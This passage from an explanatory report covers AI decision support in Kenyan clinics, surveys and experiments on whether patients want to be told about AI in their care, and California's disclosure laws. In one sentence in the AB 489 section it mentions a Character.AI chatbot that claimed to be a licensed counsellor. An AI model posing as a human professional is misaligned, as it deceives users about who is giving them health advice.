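A less drastic rule would require clinicians to write a short reason when they leave a red alert unresolved. They would still make the final decision, and Penda would learn which alerts did not suit its clinics. But the rule would add typing to an already short visit, and busy clinicians might soon enter the same stock phrase every time. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule with AI Consult.

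Coaching has the best evidence so far, though it also affects clinicians' authority. Ranking staff by their unresolved alerts puts pressure on them to clear the alerts, even if they formally remain free to disagree. A clinician worried about the ranking could reword the notes until the alert disappeared. Clinicians do not seem to have resented the arrangement. All 36 who answered the survey said AI Consult had improved their care, and Njeri compared it to "having a superior", a more senior role than the safety net Penda describes.

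The later trial added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians follow the advice, so its result applies to AI Consult in ordinary use. A clinic that coached its staff continuously might achieve more.

### What newer models could change

The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since surpassed. OpenAI had already said in July 2025 that models had improved rapidly and that their performance was no longer the limiting factor. Penda can replace the model without rebuilding AI Consult, but nobody seems to have published a test of the tool with a newer model.

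The reviewers accepted about 92 per cent of the red alerts, so a better model could improve those only a little. It could help more by catching errors in visits that now end with a green tick, and by recommending medicines and tests that the clinics have. A more accurate alert would have no effect if the clinician closed it without acting on it.

Comparing a newer model with GPT-4o may be easier for Penda than running another trial against no AI. Robert Korom, its chief medical officer, told TIME after the 2025 study that Penda probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. A comparison between models would also have to measure speed. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and better advice from a slower model might arrive after the patient had left for the pharmacy.

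## What patients expect to be told about AI in their care

AI Consult's alerts appear on the clinician's screen, where the patient may never notice them. Patients in the Kenyan clinics were about equally satisfied whether or not their clinician had the tool, so background software doesn't necessarily make a visit feel worse. But most people say they would want to know it was being used.

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people, designed to represent all US adults. In June 2026, 72 per cent said it was extremely or very important that doctors and other providers tell them about using AI in their care, while 7 per cent considered it unimportant. Eighty-one per cent wanted to be told when AI makes a diagnosis, and 56 per cent wanted to be told when it schedules an appointment.

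Many patients do not know whether AI has been used in their care. In the same survey, 16 per cent said a provider had used it, 37 per cent said none had, and 46 per cent were unsure. Healthcare Dive cites a survey from early 2026 in which 72 per cent of US physicians used AI for at least one purpose in their practice. The figures are not directly comparable, because a doctor may use AI for only some patients or only for paperwork, but many of the patients who answered "no" are probably wrong.

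Most people also want more control over whether a provider uses AI in their care. Fifty-three per cent felt they had little or no say, and 63 per cent wanted more, while 21 per cent were comfortable with what they had. "More say" is not defined in the published results, and could mean a right to refuse or just a chance to ask questions.

### Surveys of patients in Europe and in 43 countries

The European Patients' Forum's *What do patients think about AI in healthcare?* (2026) asked about control over AI in more detail. The Forum, an umbrella group of patient organizations, received 874 responses in 2025. About 38 per cent accepted AI in background tasks but wanted a right to refuse it in medical decisions. Another 30 per cent wanted full control over every use, including scheduling, and 29 per cent trusted AI as long as professionals oversaw the final decisions.

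Data Saves Lives' *Take part in a Survey on the Use of AI in Healthcare* invited patients, carers and patient representatives to answer online. Of those who responded, 93 per cent thought doctors should tell patients about AI at the start of a visit or treatment, 82 per cent wanted to hear it from their doctor or another professional, and 61 per cent supported a separate consent form for AI. These figures probably overstate demand among patients in general, because an online invitation tends to attract people who already care about the subject. The only other answers reported for the question about timing were "on request" and "unnecessary", so anyone who wanted to be told without having to ask would have chosen the start of the visit.

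A much larger survey helps explain why patients want to be told about AI, although it did not ask about disclosure. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. If AI and doctors were about equally accurate, 72.9 per cent wanted them to make a diagnosis together, with the doctor deciding, and 4.4 per cent wanted AI to diagnose alone. Most patients (70.2 per cent) preferred an accurate AI whose reasoning is clear to a more accurate one whose reasoning is not. Patients with these preferences need to know that AI was involved before they can ask who decided and why.

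More than half of patients in very poor health (111 of 199) had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7 per cent of those in very good health. The patients who receive the most care may therefore be the ones who most want to be told about AI. However, the hospitals ran the survey in 2023 and included whoever was willing to answer. Hellmich (2025) reports that the researchers have begun a follow-up survey because attitudes may have changed since then.

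### How a doctor's tool affects the patient

Patients usually cannot check a diagnosis, so they rely on the doctor to have weighed the evidence and to answer for the result. When software has suggested the diagnosis, they also rely on a system they did not choose and on the company that supplies it, even if the tool is meant only for clinicians. The doctor may also follow the system when it is wrong, as many did in the trials with planted errors.

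In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) asked 51 patients with prostate cancer at a Belgian hospital to imagine a tool that uses scans, blood tests and medical history to help decide whether someone needs a biopsy. Most agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45 per cent were willing to have such tools used in their own care, and another 45 per cent were unsure.

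The researchers also interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. Participants found AI errors less acceptable than physicians' errors. Patients held the physician responsible for any mistake, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it." This meant physicians had to answer for a system they could not inspect or change. A radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know", which makes it hard for a doctor to tell a patient how certain a result is.

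In a small study at one hospital, some patients asked for more information so that they could take part in the decision, while others preferred to leave such matters to the physician. Survey percentages can hide such differences.

Doctors also disagree about how patients might react to being told about AI. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support* (2025), three ophthalmologists who had used AI decision support said their patients had not known about it. One participant thought patients might feel safer knowing a machine had also checked. Another pointed out that public opinion on AI is sharply divided, so mentioning it might affect trust.

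### Identical advice with different labels

Experiments mostly support the more worried doctors. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people four written exchanges in which someone asked for medical advice on subjects such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, which the researchers randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or an AI chatbot with a doctor's revisions.

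In the first of two studies, with 1,050 people of many nationalities, participants rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable and 0.27 less empathetic when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a doctor. Adding to the AI label that a doctor had reviewed the advice made no detectable difference. The pattern was the same in the second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population. Participants were also at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing to follow the advice when the label said AI had been involved.

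ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had corrected it, so the label that mentioned both AI and a doctor was the accurate one. That label made people less willing to follow the advice, but it had no significant effect on whether they saved a link to the service that had supposedly given it. Participants were also judging other people's problems, in 2023 or 2024, when fewer people had used a chatbot for their own.

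Mentioning AI can also affect how people see the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults each saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. One group's advertisements did not mention AI, while the other groups' advertisements said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table shows how much each mention lowered the doctors' ratings, in standard deviations.

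| Stated use of AI | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Diagnosis | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Treatment | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

All these reductions were statistically significant, but the differences between the three uses of AI were not. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to book an appointment was 3.61 without AI, 3.32 with administrative AI and 3.16 with diagnostic AI.

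This is hard to reconcile with the hospital survey by Busch and colleagues, in which 71.4 per cent of patients said they would prefer a facility that uses AI. They suggest that patients may take AI as a sign of a modern hospital. People might welcome a modern hospital and still want a family doctor who does not seem to need help. An advertisement is also an unusual way to learn about a doctor's software. Patients who hear about it from a doctor they have known for years may react quite differently, which the experiment did not test.

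### Messages that AI drafted

Doctors in many health systems can now have AI draft replies to patients' messages. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested such replies on 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Participants read messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. For each message, the researchers varied whether GPT-3.5 or doctors had written the reply. They separately varied whether the reply came with a notice crediting AI, a notice crediting a human or no notice.

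On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher, and their sense of being cared for 0.43 points higher, with the AI's replies than with the doctors'. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. A notice crediting AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a notice crediting a human (interval 0.05 to 0.22), and by 0.09 points compared with no notice (0.01 to 0.17), whether AI or a doctor had written the reply. With the AI notice, 78 per cent of participants were satisfied, compared with 81 per cent with no notice.

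The penalty is therefore much smaller than the benefit of the better reply. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant evidence that the notice's effect depended on whether an AI or a doctor wrote the text, so the two effects can be added. An AI draft with an honest notice would score about 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points higher than a doctor's reply with no notice. The panel members were volunteers, and about 80 per cent of those whose education was known had a degree, so other patients might react more strongly. Doctors who took more time over their replies might also close the gap.

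Whether health advice is labelled as coming from a nurse or from AI may matter less than the advice itself. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), participants found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse, but whether the advice seemed intuitive made a bigger difference.

### Reasons to tell patients anyway

Patients want to be told when AI is used in their care, but they think less of the advice or the doctor when they are told. Cavalier and colleagues argue that clinics should disclose it even if satisfaction scores fall, because patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including where a message came from. They also argue that doctors already have more power than patients and should not add to it by hiding things.

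In these experiments, participants reacted to a message with no notice about who wrote it much as they did to one credited to a human, which suggests that they assumed a person had written it. If so, saying nothing about AI keeps patients satisfied only because they wrongly believe a person wrote the message. Patients who later discover the truth may feel deceived, and might then doubt messages the doctor did write. None of these experiments measured that reaction, so the long-term effects of not telling patients are unknown.

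Knowing that AI was involved can also help patients question the advice they get. Someone who knows that AI drafted a reply about a side effect can ask whether the reply accounts for a medicine they stopped last week. Some loss of trust after disclosure may be reasonable, because people who cannot judge the advice have little to go on except its source.

The best reason to hesitate about disclosing AI use is that patients may then ignore good advice. But Reis and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, and real patients might follow the advice anyway. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (2026), a commentary on AI in health communication, calls for trials that measure trust and whether patients follow advice. It also recommends treating disclosure as "policy, not etiquette", so that it does not depend on the individual doctor.

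The content of a notice may reduce the penalty. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) found that trust and willingness to use AI rose most when people learned that a professional oversees it, that a regulator has approved it, that it performs well and that it adds something to their care. The finding on oversight seems to conflict with the 2024 experiments, in which a doctor's review did not help. Perhaps patients need to be told what the doctor does, not just that one was involved. A clinic can give these assurances only where they are true.

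The wording patients prefer is not always the most informative. Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five notices, and the most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It does not use the term "AI", and it names the doctor as the author, which would mislead patients if the doctor had only glanced at the draft.

### Limiting notices to uses that affect decisions

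If a clinic tells patients about every use of AI, they may stop reading the notices. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice will mean little to patients and a technical explanation may overwhelm them. In the advertising experiment, even administrative AI made doctors seem less trustworthy, so a notice about scheduling software could reduce patients' trust without giving them anything to decide.

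This suggests limiting individual notices to uses that could change a diagnosis, a treatment or what a patient does next. It is not always clear which uses these are, because software that seems administrative can also affect care. For example, if software that takes notes during an appointment records the wrong dose, another doctor may later rely on the mistake.

Such a limit would still disappoint the 56 per cent of Americans who want to be told when AI is used in scheduling. A general notice could inform them with little effort. The European Patients' Forum describes Czech recommendations that clinics inform patients in advance through websites or waiting-room materials and note AI use in the medical record. Clinics could also ask patients how much they want to know, which Cavalier and colleagues consider ethically reasonable but hard to manage.

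In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* (2025), physicians favoured openness but expected to decide for themselves when and how to mention AI. Leaving the choice to doctors would be simpler, but patients of less forthcoming doctors would not learn about the AI used in their care or know to ask about it.

### What California requires

California's AB 3030, a narrow law that took effect on 1 January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their health (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and end of an audio message.

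The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. It also excludes administrative matters such as appointments and bills. The table shows the Pew survey's figures alongside a plain reading of the law.

| Use of AI | Want to be told | Does AB 3030 require a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing scans | 81% | Not for the analysis itself |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | Not for the diagnosis itself |
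| Explaining laboratory results | 80% | Yes, if generative AI produces the explanation and no provider reviews it |
| Taking notes at an appointment | 72% | No, because the notes are not a message to the patient |
| Ordering refills from a pharmacy | 64% | Not for the order itself |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | No |

The exemption for reviewed messages probably covers most of the AI drafts that doctors send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in real pilots nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them. The exemption can be defended because it gives clinics a reason to have someone check these messages, and the clinician who sends one takes responsibility for it. But the law does not define how careful the review must be. The label experiments also suggest that AI's involvement still matters to patients after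 a doctor has reviewed the message.

California's Medical Practice Act also does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), although privacy laws may apply when doctors record a conversation. A Californian doctor who consults AI about a diagnosis and then explains it in person can therefore comply with both the Act and AB 3030 without mentioning AI. Even when AB 3030 requires a notice, that notice may not satisfy patients. Only 5 per cent of respondents to the European survey thought a simple mention of AI was enough, while 68 per cent wanted a plain explanation of how it is used.

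A second law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, bans terms in an AI system's advertising or operation that imply that a licensed human professional is providing its care or advice. It applies to companies that develop or deploy such systems. Each use of a banned term counts as a separate violation, and licensing boards can seek court orders to stop violations. The law seems to cover a chatbot that claims to be a licensed counsellor, as one on Character.AI did.

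AB 489 does not require a system to disclose that it is AI. Unlike the Illinois law, which restricts who may provide therapy, it also does not stop AI from giving health advice. A chatbot that sounds warm and claims no professional title could comply with AB 489 and still leave some users thinking they were talking to a nurse.

A newer bill, AB 1979, was still before the legislature in August 2026. It would require clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can exercise independent judgement when AI informs their decisions, and would prohibit AI from performing licensed clinical work on its own. It would exempt record-keeping and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders. Unlike AB 3030 and AB 489, it would also require companies offering health chatbots to consumers to follow the state's medical confidentiality law. The Medical Board's summary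 of the bill mentions no new duty to tell patients when AI has informed a doctor's decision.
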